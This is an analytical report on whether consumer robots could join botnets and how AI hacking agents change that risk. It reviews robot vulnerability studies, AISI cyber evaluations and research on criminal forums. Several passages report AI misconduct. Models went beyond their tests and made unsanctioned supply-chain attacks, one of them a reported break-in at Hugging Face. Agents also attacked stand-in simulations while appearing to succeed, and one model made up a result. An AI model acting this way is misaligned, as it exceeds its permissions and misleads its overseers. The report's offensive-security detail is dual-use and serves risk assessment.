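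The traffic that Cloudflare classifies as Mirai, a label it uses for the whole family of related malware, is a better sign of infected devices. Cloudflare reports that this traffic made up 46.5% of the data in network-layer attacks and peaked at 57 petabytes in August, but it doesn't make clear whether the percentage covers August or the full quarter. In either case, Mirai's descendants were still producing a large part of the attack traffic ten years after Mirai appeared.

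New botnets keep appearing, some of them small. Over six days in September, researchers in China counted about 2,015 active devices in the country that belonged to a botnet called FlyLegit, according to IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026). FlyLegit spreads through weak passwords and old router flaws, much as Mirai did, but unlike the original Mirai, it survives a restart.

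### Whether robots have been recruited

In the most recent figures, routers and cameras accounted for more than 93% of targeted attacks on connected devices (Pogorelec, 2026, *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks*). Gateways, which link other devices to the internet, came third, and video recorders fourth. The figures come from the security company Zscaler, which blocked 7.4 million malware transactions involving connected devices between September 2025 and August 2026. Mirai accounted for 92.9% of the different malware files that Zscaler found.

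Pogorelec also mentions solar-power monitors and internet telephones, but no robots. Gateways, recorders and all lower-ranked device types together accounted for less than 7% of the attacks, so robots, ranked fifth at best, could have accounted for at most about 2.3%.

This is limited evidence about homes. Zscaler's customers are organisations, and manufacturers and technology firms drew most of the attacks, so there were few robot vacuums to attack. The data also record attempts that Zscaler blocked rather than successful infections.

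Antonakakis and colleagues linked Mirai's passwords to 84 devices or manufacturers. The products were mainly routers, cameras, recorders, storage drives, printers and TV receivers, and robots are not among the types listed. But they could not identify most of the infected devices. An infected vacuum would also be hard to spot from outside the home, because the devices in a home usually share one public internet address and the victim of an attack cannot tell which one sent the traffic.

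Probably few robots, if any, have joined a botnet. A shortage of robots is unlikely to be the reason. Routers outnumber them, but a botnet needs only a few hundred thousand devices with the same weakness. Mirai did most of its damage with fewer than 300,000. Roborock alone ships more vacuums than that in a month, and tokay0 saw 1.5 million Shark devices in one cloud region in a day. The robot market is also concentrated in a few companies, much like the market for the cameras that Mirai infected.

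Exposure is a better explanation. A router has to be connected directly to the internet, and many owners make their cameras reachable from the internet so that they can watch remotely. A vacuum connects outwards to its maker's cloud, so a botnet that scans random addresses never finds it. Kimwolf's method could bring an attacker onto the same Wi-Fi, but the attacker could take over the robot only if it accepted commands from unknown devices on that network. The TV boxes did, and one technique worked on many brands because they used only a handful of circuit boards. Robots differ more between makers, so an attacker would have to study each make separately.

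An attacker who exploits a flaw in the maker's cloud avoids this problem, because the flaw can give access to a whole fleet without any scanning. No botnet operator is known to have used such a flaw against robots. The maker can fix it on its own servers, as DJI and SharkNinja did, whereas nobody could fix from one place all the cameras that Mirai infected.

Robots would be about as available to an attacker as cameras are. A robot vacuum spends most of the day on its dock, powered and connected so that the owner can start it from the app. This makes it more dependable for an attacker than a TV box that somebody switches off at night. Mowers are less useful because many spend the winter in a shed, and a child's robot may sit in a drawer with a flat battery.

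Robots differ most from the devices Mirai usually infected in how they get updates. Many old routers and cameras never receive any, and Zscaler still saw attempts to exploit a 13-year-old flaw in a Linksys router. Most robots can get new firmware from their maker with little effort from the owner. The Deutsche Telekom routers were similar. Their flaw was in the system that managed them remotely, but the company could repair them quickly because it could send out updates centrally. A robot loses that advantage once its maker stops supporting it, and Yarbo's updates made its robots less secure by restoring the shared password.

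A criminal who did get control of a large fleet could rent it out as residential proxies instead of using it for DDoS attacks. Aisuru's operators began doing this with hundreds of thousands of infected devices in October 2025. Renting out proxies pays more steadily than DDoS attacks and attracts less attention. A vacuum would work well as a proxy because it is on a home connection all day and its owner would see nothing unusual, but TV boxes work too and are much easier to infect. IntelFusions listed another botnet of 450,000 TV boxes at the end of November 2026.

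## What AI agents have found in consumer robots

With an AI agent, an attacker could need much less work to study each make of robot separately. In March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published the most direct public test of this idea. Their agent, with people guiding it, examined a robot mower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot, and they reported 38 vulnerabilities after about seven hours. Most of the findings look sound, but they do not show what a beginner could do, because specialists ran the agent.

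### How the study worked

The agent, CAI (Cybersecurity AI), is open-source software from Alias Robotics, Mayoral-Vilches's company. His co-authors on the study include Lucas Apa of IOActive, and Olivier Laflamme and Ruikai Peng, who also found flaws in Unitree's Go2.

For each robot, the team gave CAI the product's name and access to the machine, but no manuals or earlier research. CAI looked for the robot's network and radio connections, tested them for weaknesses and wrote exploits where practical. The team then judged what a successful exploit would mean in real use. A person supervised throughout and stepped in for safety when a test reached a maker's cloud service.

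| Robot | Critical | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow mower | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Hypershell X exoskeleton | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| All three | 16 | 14 | 6 | 2 | 38 |

The Hookii mower was the clearest case of one robot exposing a fleet. Anyone on the same local network could gain root access to it without a password. CAI then found a login for the maker's message broker stored on the mower, the same login that was on every Hookii mower. The broker still had its factory administrator password, which let CAI list 267 connected mowers. The study reports that CAI could send commands to any of them, but does not describe moving a stranger's mower.

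The mower sent its position every 30 seconds without encryption. It also has its own mobile-data connection, which owners have no documented way to turn off, so securing the home Wi-Fi would not stop this traffic. According to the broker's records, another outside client had stayed connected for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. That client may have been an intruder or a system belonging to Hookii or a partner.

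Anyone within Bluetooth range could send commands to the motors of the Hypershell exoskeleton, which helps its wearer walk. Hypershell's cloud service gave out owners' email addresses and usage records without checking who requested them. The team also found a working password for a company mailbox. The study's abstract mentions access to more than 3,300 support emails, but the team downloaded only the 20 most recent and estimated the total from the mailbox's records.

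The window cleaner had the same Bluetooth problem. CAI worked out how the robot's commands were built and tested 16 of them, including movement and factory reset. The robot also accepted firmware data without checking for the maker's signature. The team tested this only with harmless data and did not report running altered firmware on the robot.

### Which findings are weaker

Four of the 38 findings are unconfirmed. Two are exoskeleton flaws that the team identified only by reading the app's code, with no working exploit for either. One of these might reverse the settings sent to the motors and, if confirmed, could be the most dangerous flaw in the study. The other two are in the window cleaner. The team inferred one from the chip maker's usual settings, and saw the other once but could not reproduce it.

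Two more findings about the window cleaner concern data protection and have no CVSS score, although the paper rates both as high severity. For one, CAI tried 18 web addresses that might let users see, export or delete their data, and found nothing at any of them. This is weak evidence that HOBOT ignores European data protection law, because a company can also handle such requests by email.

Without these six findings, 32 remain, which is still a lot for three products. A stricter count might be even lower. For example, two of the mower's nine vulnerabilities concern its unencrypted traffic.

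The researchers also rated the severity of every flaw themselves. They chose not to apply for CVE numbers because they think the CVE catalogue does little to get products fixed, so it has no independent ratings to compare with theirs. Alias Robotics develops the tool and sells robot security, so it benefits if the tool appears powerful and robots appear insecure.

### Seven hours against 33

The study compares about 7 hours of work by CAI with an estimated 33 hours for human experts on the same three robots, which would make CAI 4.7 times as fast. According to the study, three agents working at the same time could finish in about 3 hours.

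These are not controlled measurements, according to the study's own methods section. The human figure is an estimate, and CAI's figure covers only the active analysis needed to validate most of the vulnerabilities. A person was also guiding CAI, so the 26-hour difference does not measure how much human labour CAI saved.

The abstract says that finding these flaws would previously have taken months, but 33 hours is less than one working week for one person. According to the paper, the total is several person-weeks when all the specialists involved are counted, which is still not months. IOActive nevertheless repeats the claim that AI turned months of expert analysis into hours.

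The best check on the comparison comes from an outside team, led by humans, that examined the exoskeleton separately. It took about 5 hours and, according to the study, obtained similar results. If three agents working in parallel, one per robot, would have needed about 3 hours, then no robot took CAI much longer than that. The exoskeleton must therefore have taken about 1 to 3 of the 7 hours, which makes CAI roughly 1.7 to 5 times as fast as the outside team. The saving in labour could be larger, because a team of three would have done 15 hours of work in 5 hours.

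### Has the expertise barrier gone?

Attacking a robot used to require knowledge of several fields, including its internal software, its radios and its motors. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that language models have learned much of this knowledge from manuals, security research and collections of exploits, and that an agent can apply it by testing one idea after another. They conclude that "anyone with access to state-of-the-art GenAI tools" can now attack a robot. IOActive also writes that the old barrier "no longer exists".

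One reply is that these flaws were too elementary to test the claim. A root login with no password and a broker with its factory password are among the first things a competent tester checks for. The researchers largely agree that the flaws were elementary, writing that they "do not represent sophisticated attack vectors", and IOActive says it found the same kinds of weakness in robots in 2017. If ordinary skill was enough to break into these robots, the need for expertise never protected them. The outside team's time of 5 hours supports this view.

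The reply is right about the flaws, but it should not reassure owners much, because an attacker does not need a sophisticated method if the product has no password. Until now, a niche product such as a window cleaner has probably been safe mainly because few people bothered to examine it. Some of CAI's work also took more than basic skill. To work out the window cleaner's commands, it had to reverse-engineer the phone app and the way the app communicated with the robot.

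The evidence for the word "anyone" is weaker. No beginner operated CAI, and several of the people involved were among the most experienced robot hackers in the world. Azdoufal, who came across the Romo flaw with an AI coding assistant, was a software engineer. The CAI study is also inconsistent about how much the agent did alone. It says in one place that CAI "autonomously discovered" the 38 vulnerabilities and in another that it "helped identify" them. Mayoral-Vilches (2026) prefers the word "automated" in a later paper, *Certifying Ghosts*, because today's leading agents still work with people in the loop.

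There is better evidence that AI saves specialists a lot of time. *Everything I own, owned* describes using Claude Opus 5 to examine a webcam, a monitor, a microphone, a video capture stick and a Wi-Fi lamp. TechRadar identifies the author as Schlarp, a security engineer at Amazon. The five devices took about 13 hours of AI work and 98 human prompts, some of which only told the model to continue. Schlarp left the AI to examine the capture stick overnight, and by morning it had produced a full analysis and a working update tool.

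Some of these flaws were less basic. The lamp was the only one of the five with serious protection against altered firmware, and Claude found a way around it. Claude also made a tool that stopped the webcam's recording light from coming on. Robot owners face the same risk if software controls the camera's warning.

Schlarp argues that attackers used to need a lot of skilled labour for every new model of device, and that an agent can now do this work. The evidence supports this better than the broader claim that anyone can hack a robot. Schlarp's claim matters even if beginners still fail, because one specialist could examine many more robots than before.

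### Success rates in other tests

Success rates in other tests range from 5% to 100%, mainly because the agents' tasks differ so much. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), from the developers of CAI, includes challenges on industrial robots. In *Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2026), Somma, Großpointner and colleagues used a hacking exercise built on ROS, a common set of robot software. In *VEXAIoT* (2026), Swinea, Aryal and colleagues attacked deliberately insecure training systems. In *ReproBench* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues used flaws in real firmware from connected devices.

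| Test | Task | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* | Break into industrial robots | 27 challenges | 6 (22%) |
| Somma and colleagues | Complete one robotics exercise | 5 runs | 5 (100%) |
| Swinea and colleagues | Carry out known attacks on training systems | 260 runs | 247 (95%) |
| He and colleagues | Reproduce a known flaw, given only its CVE number | 150 pairings of a model with a flaw, three tries each | 8 (5.3%) |

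The robot challenges in the first row support the reply about elementary flaws. The agent mostly solved the basic ones, such as those involving default passwords, and failed the other 21. Only five months later, in the March study, a tool from the same developers did well on robots with default passwords or no passwords. Better models may explain part of the improvement, but the consumer robots were probably also easier targets.

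Five successes in five runs is a small sample. A system that works only 55% of the time would succeed in all five runs about 5% of the time.

Swinea and colleagues ran many more trials, but on an easier task. Their system scanned a virtual machine, looked up its software in a public collection of exploits and had a language model choose and run one. In one printed example, the model based its choice of exploit partly on knowledge of which flaw the exercise was built around. In the main set of 200 runs, 11 attacks failed. The model refused to help in five, wrote faulty commands in five and made up a result in one. The 95% success rate is good evidence that agents can carry out known attacks quickly, but little evidence about whether they can find new ones.

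In the hardest task, set by He et al., the agent had to find the right firmware, unpack it, identify the faulty program, run it on a computer without the original device, and trigger the flaw. In 45.3% of the 450 runs, the agent replaced the real target with a simulation, for example by writing a stand-in program with the same flaw and attacking that. A specialist would notice the substitution, but a beginner might believe the attack had worked.

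The 5.3% rate probably understates the danger to robots. Many attempts got stuck on running the firmware without the device, a step that an attacker who buys the robot can skip. The best of the five models also did much better than average, succeeding on 5 of 30 flaws.

In July 2026 Mayoral-Vilches reported higher rates on two real robots, with an attacking agent achieving 79% of its objectives on a Unitree G1 and 75% on the Hookii mower. The attacks followed routes published in earlier studies, so these figures measure how well the agent exploits flaws more than how well it finds them. With Alias Robotics's defence product running, the rates fell to 14% and 8%, but the company was testing its own product. The paper also has at least one error, attributing all 38 vulnerabilities from the March study to the mower.

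### Where people still had to help

In tests on single devices, agents often reached their goal after an expert had prepared the work. *Codex Hacked a Samsung TV* (Phan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent gained root access to a television. Phan's team had already broken into the TV's browser, and they gave the agent the matching source code and a way to run programs on the TV. Nobody told the agent which flaw to use, but the testers often had to correct it, and the TV froze at one point.

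PentesterLab (2026) reports a similar test by Quentin Kaiser on a Netgear cable modem. The agent did much of the analysis and developed working exploits, but only after Kaiser had set up the hardware access and the tools. Preparation is sometimes easy. The researcher in *TP-Link Tapo C200* (2025), an AI-assisted examination of a home camera, could download the firmware because the maker had left it publicly accessible.

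Experts can also build the preparation into a reusable system. One engineer spent a few months building a partly autonomous system for attacking consumer network devices, as described in the abstract of the OrangeCon talk *0days on a Shoestring* (2026). According to the abstract, just asking Claude to find new flaws in a device will probably give "subpar results". Because the expertise went into building the system, a less skilled person might be able to use it.

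Agents also needed help when they were stuck. In *Cracking Firmware with Claude*, the security company Bishop Fox gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an encrypted firmware image from a SonicWall network product and unencrypted files from another version. Claude decrypted the image, which a senior researcher at the company had previously done by hand. It got stuck and needed a suggestion twice, although the article elsewhere mentions only one human question. Bishop Fox called the result "senior-level skill, junior-level autonomy". The testers could give hints more easily because they already knew that a solution existed.

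Mistakes on physical devices can be expensive. Forescout, another security company, asked Claude to adapt a working exploit from one industrial controller to a similar model. The last stage took more than eight hours and cost $535.74, with a researcher helping throughout. When the team tried to extend the attack, Claude wrote to the wrong part of the controller's memory and permanently disabled it. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI. An attacker with one expensive humanoid to practise on would also risk permanently disabling it.

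Checking the results is another bottleneck. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that raised about 5.6 times as many alerts per firmware image as earlier agents. Each alert is only a suspected flaw, and someone has to check whether it is real.

In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to point out vulnerabilities in real firmware from small devices. Given only that request, the agent produced many guesses that were hard to confirm. It did better when it had reverse-engineering tools and a list of the open-source software inside the firmware, and was required to test each idea.

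In one case, the researchers' agent reported a flaw in how a device encrypted its Bluetooth traffic. When they made it check the finding, it asked them to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, which records radio traffic, and suggested which models to get. The recording showed that the device never used the suspect code, and the agent withdrew its finding. The agent could interpret the evidence, but it needed people to insist on the test and handle the equipment.

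Newer models outperform those used in most of these tests, so agents probably need less help now. Single demonstrations are a poor measure of that change because people rarely publish failed attempts.

### What a fair test would look like

A fair test of the expertise barrier would need beginners. In a separate series of tests, Forescout studied whether inexperienced attackers with some knowledge of the field could use AI agents to find and exploit new flaws. This came close to a fair test, but the people working with the agents were Forescout's own experienced researchers.

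*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that offers a better model. It randomly assigned novices to work with language models or with only the internet. The novices had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five laboratory tasks. The researchers registered their plan before the participants began.

A robot version could have four groups: beginners with and without AI, and specialists with and without AI. Everyone would get the same robots and the same amount of time. Comparing the two groups of specialists would show how much time AI saves. If beginners with AI did about as well as specialists without it, specialist skill would no longer be a barrier. The March study has results only for specialists with AI, and for one human-led team on one robot.

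The groups could be fairly small if the effect is as large as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest. Suppose 60% of beginners with AI could take over a robot, compared with 20% of beginners without it. With about 23 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The choice of robots would matter as much as the number of people. Some should be well protected, since a test with only weak robots cannot show where agents fail. The organisers could also plant unpublished flaws. A model could not have learned about these in training, and the organisers would know which ones each group missed. The makers would have to provide separate test servers so that participants did not access strangers' robots.

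Reviewers who do not know which group wrote each report should confirm the flaws and rate their severity. They should also count false reports, because a beginner who receives one real flaw among 50 invented ones may not be able to tell which is real. Specialists would be the hardest participants to recruit, so a smaller trial could compare only beginners with and without AI. This would still test the claim that anyone can now find such flaws.

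## How AI changes the risk from large fleets

To attack a fleet, someone must find a flaw, gain access to a robot, reach the rest of the fleet, keep control when the maker reacts, and profit from the attack. AI has made the first two tasks much easier. There is less evidence that it helps with the other three, and the criminals whom researchers have studied use it mostly for fraud.

### What AI could do by late 2026

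The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack. Its hardest test is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into this network in every completed run without human help. AISI had deliberately left a weak route into its earlier networks, but not into this one.

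GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test is good evidence that AI can break into a fairly well-protected network that nobody is guarding, but weaker evidence that it can break into a company whose staff respond to alarms.

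This ability has grown quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an easier AISI network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February estimate that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend.

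AI has also attacked real targets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes this as one of several incidents in which models went beyond the tests they had been given.

Open-weight models are easier for criminals to misuse than closed models, which run on servers controlled by companies such as OpenAI. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

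The gap has stayed about the same since then, though both kinds of model have improved. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and made it downloadable in November. On three new test networks it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the hardest of AISI's networks.

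These tests used simulated company networks, with no robots, Bluetooth setup, motors or unusual firmware. The results are most relevant to attacks on robots that depend on ordinary computers, such as those in a manufacturer's cloud.

### Finding a flaw

AI speeds up the slow work of reading firmware and phone apps before an attack, as the study of the Hookii, Hypershell and HOBOT robots showed.

Newer models can also find logic mistakes, where the software does the wrong thing without crashing. Older automated tools mostly detect crashes, so these mistakes are hard for them to find. Modern Robotics reports that Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known logic mistakes when testers gave them the code and no hints. The training data might have described some of these mistakes, but the models also found new ones, including more than a hundred in one part of Linux, so memorization cannot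 explain all of their success.

The missing permission check in DJI's cloud was a mistake of this kind, but an outsider normally cannot read the code on a maker's servers and has to work out its rules by sending requests and studying the replies. Claude's skill at reading code is therefore more useful to DJI's own engineers, who can give it the whole program.

Attackers who use AI still need something to examine. If the firmware is not available online, somebody usually has to buy the robot and open it. AI agents can work on many products at once, but they need the firmware for each one, and often the robot itself.

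### Gaining access

Open-weight models have improved most visibly at the next task, turning the flaw into a working exploit. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit for a given vulnerability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) describes the benchmark, and *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports the scores. In October, Moonshot published results from its own test of exploiting real flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figures.

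| Model | ExploitBench, July 2026 | Moonshot's test, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US models (average) | 76.2% | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | Not given | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking material left in training | Not given | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Not given | 85.7% |

The two tests may differ in difficulty, but Kimi K3 scored almost the same on both. If the tests are comparable, a model that anyone can download now does about as well as the leading American models did in July. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, which lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. DeepSeek's model scored higher, and an attacker could use it instead.

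Attackers don't need this skill to break into many consumer robots. Azdoufal reached the Romo fleet with his own valid token, and the Hookii mower gave root access without a password. The benchmark results matter more for better-protected robots, such as the G1 after Unitree replaced the shared key that UniPwn had exploited.

AI also does nothing about distance, so a Bluetooth attack still needs somebody near the robot.

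### Reaching the rest of the fleet

How far an attacker can get from one robot to others in the fleet depends mainly on the rule the cloud server uses to grant permissions. If the rule is correct, an attacker with a better AI model may still find an exception to it, but cannot use a permission that the server does not grant.

If the access rule is too broad, as it was for the Romo and Shark vacuums, an attacker hardly needs AI. An ordinary program can repeat the same request a million times using less computing power than a language model would.

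AI could help an attacker more against the maker than against the robot. A company's staff need access to manage the broker and publish firmware updates. An intruder who gained that access could affect the whole fleet, even if customers could not reach one another's robots. Zero Energy is closer to this kind of attack than to an attack on a vacuum, because the models had to find their way through an unfamiliar company network.

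This route probably deserves more attention than it gets in discussions of robot security, though the evidence for it is so far indirect. None of the robot cases described above began with a break-in to the maker's office network, and nobody was monitoring AISI's network. A large maker may have a security team that would notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack, but a small one may not.

### Keeping control

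An attacker who relies on a flaw in the cloud can lose access to the whole fleet at once, as Azdoufal did when DJI repaired its servers. The attacker could use AI to look for another flaw, but would have to start again at the first task.

An attacker's control is harder to remove if they have changed the software on each robot. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) expect that malicious programs could use a language model to keep rewriting themselves so that antivirus software does not recognise them, though they did not build such a program. This would add little on a robot vacuum, which is unlikely to run antivirus software. Blocking the maker's updates would be a more effective way to keep control, and it does not require AI.

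Some companies already describe botnets as AI-driven. In *Netscout doubles DDoS defense capacity to counter AI-driven botnets* (Kerner, 2026), Carlos Morales of Netscout says attackers use AI to find and exploit flaws, choose targets and switch between methods of attack. He says this has made botnets bigger, but the article contains no measurements to support this. It accompanied an announcement that Netscout had raised its capacity for absorbing attacks from 15 to 33 terabits per second, so the company was selling protection against the threat it described.

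Some techniques the article attributes to AI are much older, such as protecting hijacked devices against rival operators, which Mirai did in 2016. Morales also says that large botnets no longer need to trick other people's servers into sending traffic for them, but Cloudflare found a shift towards that method in the first half of 2026. Both claims may be right, because Morales was talking about the largest botnets and Cloudflare counted attacks of all sizes.

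Badly controlled proxy companies are a simpler explanation for Kimwolf's growth than AI. Its operators may have used AI to write some of the code, but they could have done everything described in the published accounts without it.

### Making a profit

Carlini and colleagues put the criminal's calculation into a formula:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

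AI can lower the cost of an attack, which the robot studies measure, and might also raise the profit per victim. Criminals usually treat every hijacked device alike, for example by adding it to a botnet, because studying each one takes too much work. A language model could check whether a device has a camera or microphone and search the recordings for something valuable. Carlini and colleagues described this possibility for household devices but did not test it.

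Researchers tested the sorting of stolen text on about half a million public emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. A conventional tool found about 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its results were correct. A language model found more than 600, with over 95% correct. Without human help, a model also found evidence that an executive was having an affair, which a blackmailer could use.

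Sorting all the emails with the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. Energize Lab's service held 13 million conversations from 68,000 Eiliko robots. If a conversation is about as long as an email, sorting them at the same price would cost roughly $1,600 to $2,600, or 2 to 4 cents per robot, so cost would not have stopped an attacker from searching the text. Video takes much more computing to analyze, and most footage from robot vacuums shows the floor.

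A blackmailer would still have to contact the victim, make a believable threat, collect the money and avoid arrest. AI can write the message, but it does not prevent a frightened customer from calling the police or make a bank or cryptocurrency exchange less likely to freeze the payment.

### An example with small fleets

According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, work on three robots in March took about 7 hours with AI, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts, or about 2.3 hours per robot instead of 11. The formula shows how this difference could change an attacker's choice of target.

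Suppose an attacker values an hour of work at $100 and makes $1 from each hijacked robot. Without AI, the analysis costs $1,100, so the attacker profits only if the fleet has more than 1,100 robots. AI lowers the cost to about $233, so 234 robots are enough. The Hookii broker listed 267 connected mowers. Under these assumptions, attacking them would lose $833 without AI and earn about $34 with it.

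The example assumes that both rough time figures are accurate, that every product takes the same time to examine, that the same exploit works on every robot in the fleet, and that the maker does not repair the flaw before the attacker has earned a dollar from each robot. The hourly rate and the dollar per robot are invented. Other values would change both thresholds, but the threshold with AI would still be 4.7 times lower as long as labour was the only cost.

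Attackers usually have other costs too. If the attacker first buys a $300 vacuum to practise on, the totals become $1,400 without AI and $533 with it, and the threshold falls by a factor of only 2.6. For a $5,000 machine such as the Yarbo base unit, the totals are $6,100 and $5,233, so AI saves about 14%. An attacker who can find the flaw from the phone app alone doesn't need to buy the robot. AI fees would also reduce the saving. Adding $168, the median cost of a Zero Energy run, would make the attack on the Hookii mowers unprofitable again.

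But AI fees are falling quickly. In early 2025 Carlini and colleagues had a model check 200 little-used Chrome extensions, and it found three serious flaws for $270, or $90 each. They doubted that such searches would pay, because even companies with millions of users paid an average reward of only $501 for reports of a common kind of website flaw. They expected that to change as models became cheaper. In July 2026 AISI compared two models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. The closed model, Claude Opus 4.5, cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. At that ratio, each of the extension flaws would cost about $2 to find.

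When AI reduces the work needed to attack a product, harm grows by a smaller proportion. Five makers shipped 75% of robot vacuums in the second quarter of 2026, and their fleets were large enough to attract attackers before AI. Suppose that only those five makers' vacuums had been worth attacking, and that AI then made every other maker's worthwhile too. The number of vacuums worth attacking would rise by a third, even though the work per product had fallen by almost 80%. This estimate assumes that each maker's robots form one fleet and that makers' shares of robots in use match their shares of shipments.

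However, the additional robots could be more dangerous than average. A few hundred mowers could hurt more people than many thousands of vacuums. A small maker may also have nobody assigned to answer security reports at the weekend. Counting robots therefore understates the harm that attacks on small fleets could do.

### What criminals have used AI for

There is much more evidence about what AI can do in tests than about what criminals do with it. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. They considered two possibilities. The more disruptive was that one person could buy an automated package that did the work of a whole gang. The milder was that AI coding assistants would let more beginners into cybercrime but otherwise leave the business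 unchanged.

Hughes and colleagues found little sign of either. Skilled criminals used AI for ordinary programming, such as checking errors and looking up commands. Beginners found it less useful than the ready-made scripts that already circulate on the forums. The larger changes were in fraud and in running networks of fake social media accounts. They also found encouraging evidence that safeguards on mainstream AI products were limiting misuse.

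Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, reached a similar result on Dread, a forum on the anonymous Tor network. They examined about 68,000 posts and 305,000 comments from communities concerned with fraud, and arranged these communities by their part in a crime. People who were learning and preparing discussed AI often, but AI had made little difference in the communities about attacking banks and laundering the proceeds. Those two communities contributed less than 5% of the posts and comments, so the evidence about them is less detailed.

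The same paper cites FBI figures showing over 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with reported losses of more than $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. A criminal who can earn such sums by deceiving people has little reason to learn how a window-cleaning robot encodes its commands.

Neither study covers the newest models. Sundriyal and colleagues collected posts up to January 2026, and Hughes and colleagues published in March, a month before Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's easier network. Forum users may also keep their best methods private. Hughes and colleagues excluded organised crime groups and government hackers, who have more money and skill, so their findings are little help in judging whether a foreign intelligence service uses AI to look for cameras near a military base.

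### The case that AI raises the risk sharply

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say AI has helped attackers far more than defenders. Their best argument is that several AI agents can examine different robots at the same time, so makers of unusual products could no longer rely on attackers ignoring them. Carlini and colleagues make the same argument about little-used software in general, and the cost example supports it.

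AI may also shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use in an attack. When tokay0 described the Shark flaw a week before the repair, withholding the exploit code gave SharkNinja some protection. That protection weakens if a model can rebuild the exploit from the description. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite research in which AI reproduced working exploits for published flaws at an average cost of $2.77 each. Agents did much worse on connected devices in the ReproBench test, where they had to find and run the firmware themselves. This difficulty may not last, given how much models have improved in other hacking tests.

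The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, also sees a sharp rise in risk. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". This refers to organisations generally, including robot makers, rather than to home robots.

Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* calls a major incident involving hijacked robots or similar machines "almost certain" within a decade. Recorded Future sells information about such threats. The paper's argument is mostly about badly secured robots and their growing numbers, so it would apply even if attackers never used AI. The paper also says researchers found Unitree's G1 transmitting audio and video, but the recorded messages did not confirm this.

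Sorting stolen recordings may be the most important part of this case for households. A stranger with access to 10,000 cameras could never watch all the footage, and the tedium of the task protected most owners. A model could go through all of it and flag the few minutes in which somebody reads out a card number or undresses. The Enron test shows that this works well for text, but nobody has published a comparable test with footage from robots.

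### The case that it does not

The security writer Bruce Schneier was less surprised by the DJI case. "The IoT [internet of things] is horribly insecure, but we already knew that," he wrote in *Hacking a Robot Vacuum* (Schneier, 2026). Mirai needed only a short list of passwords and one router flaw. Its descendants are still widespread, and attackers whose methods still work have little need for better ones.

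Profit may be the real limit because, according to Hughes and colleagues, much of the work in cybercrime is dull administration, such as finding customers, answering their complaints and getting the money out. Cheaper exploits do not help with this work, although AI might.

UniPwn is a small test of this argument. Its publication let criminals skip the two tasks that AI makes easier, yet no botnet is known to have taken over Unitree's robots. The need to be within Bluetooth range and the small number of humanoids help explain this, but so does the lack of an obvious way to make money from the robots.

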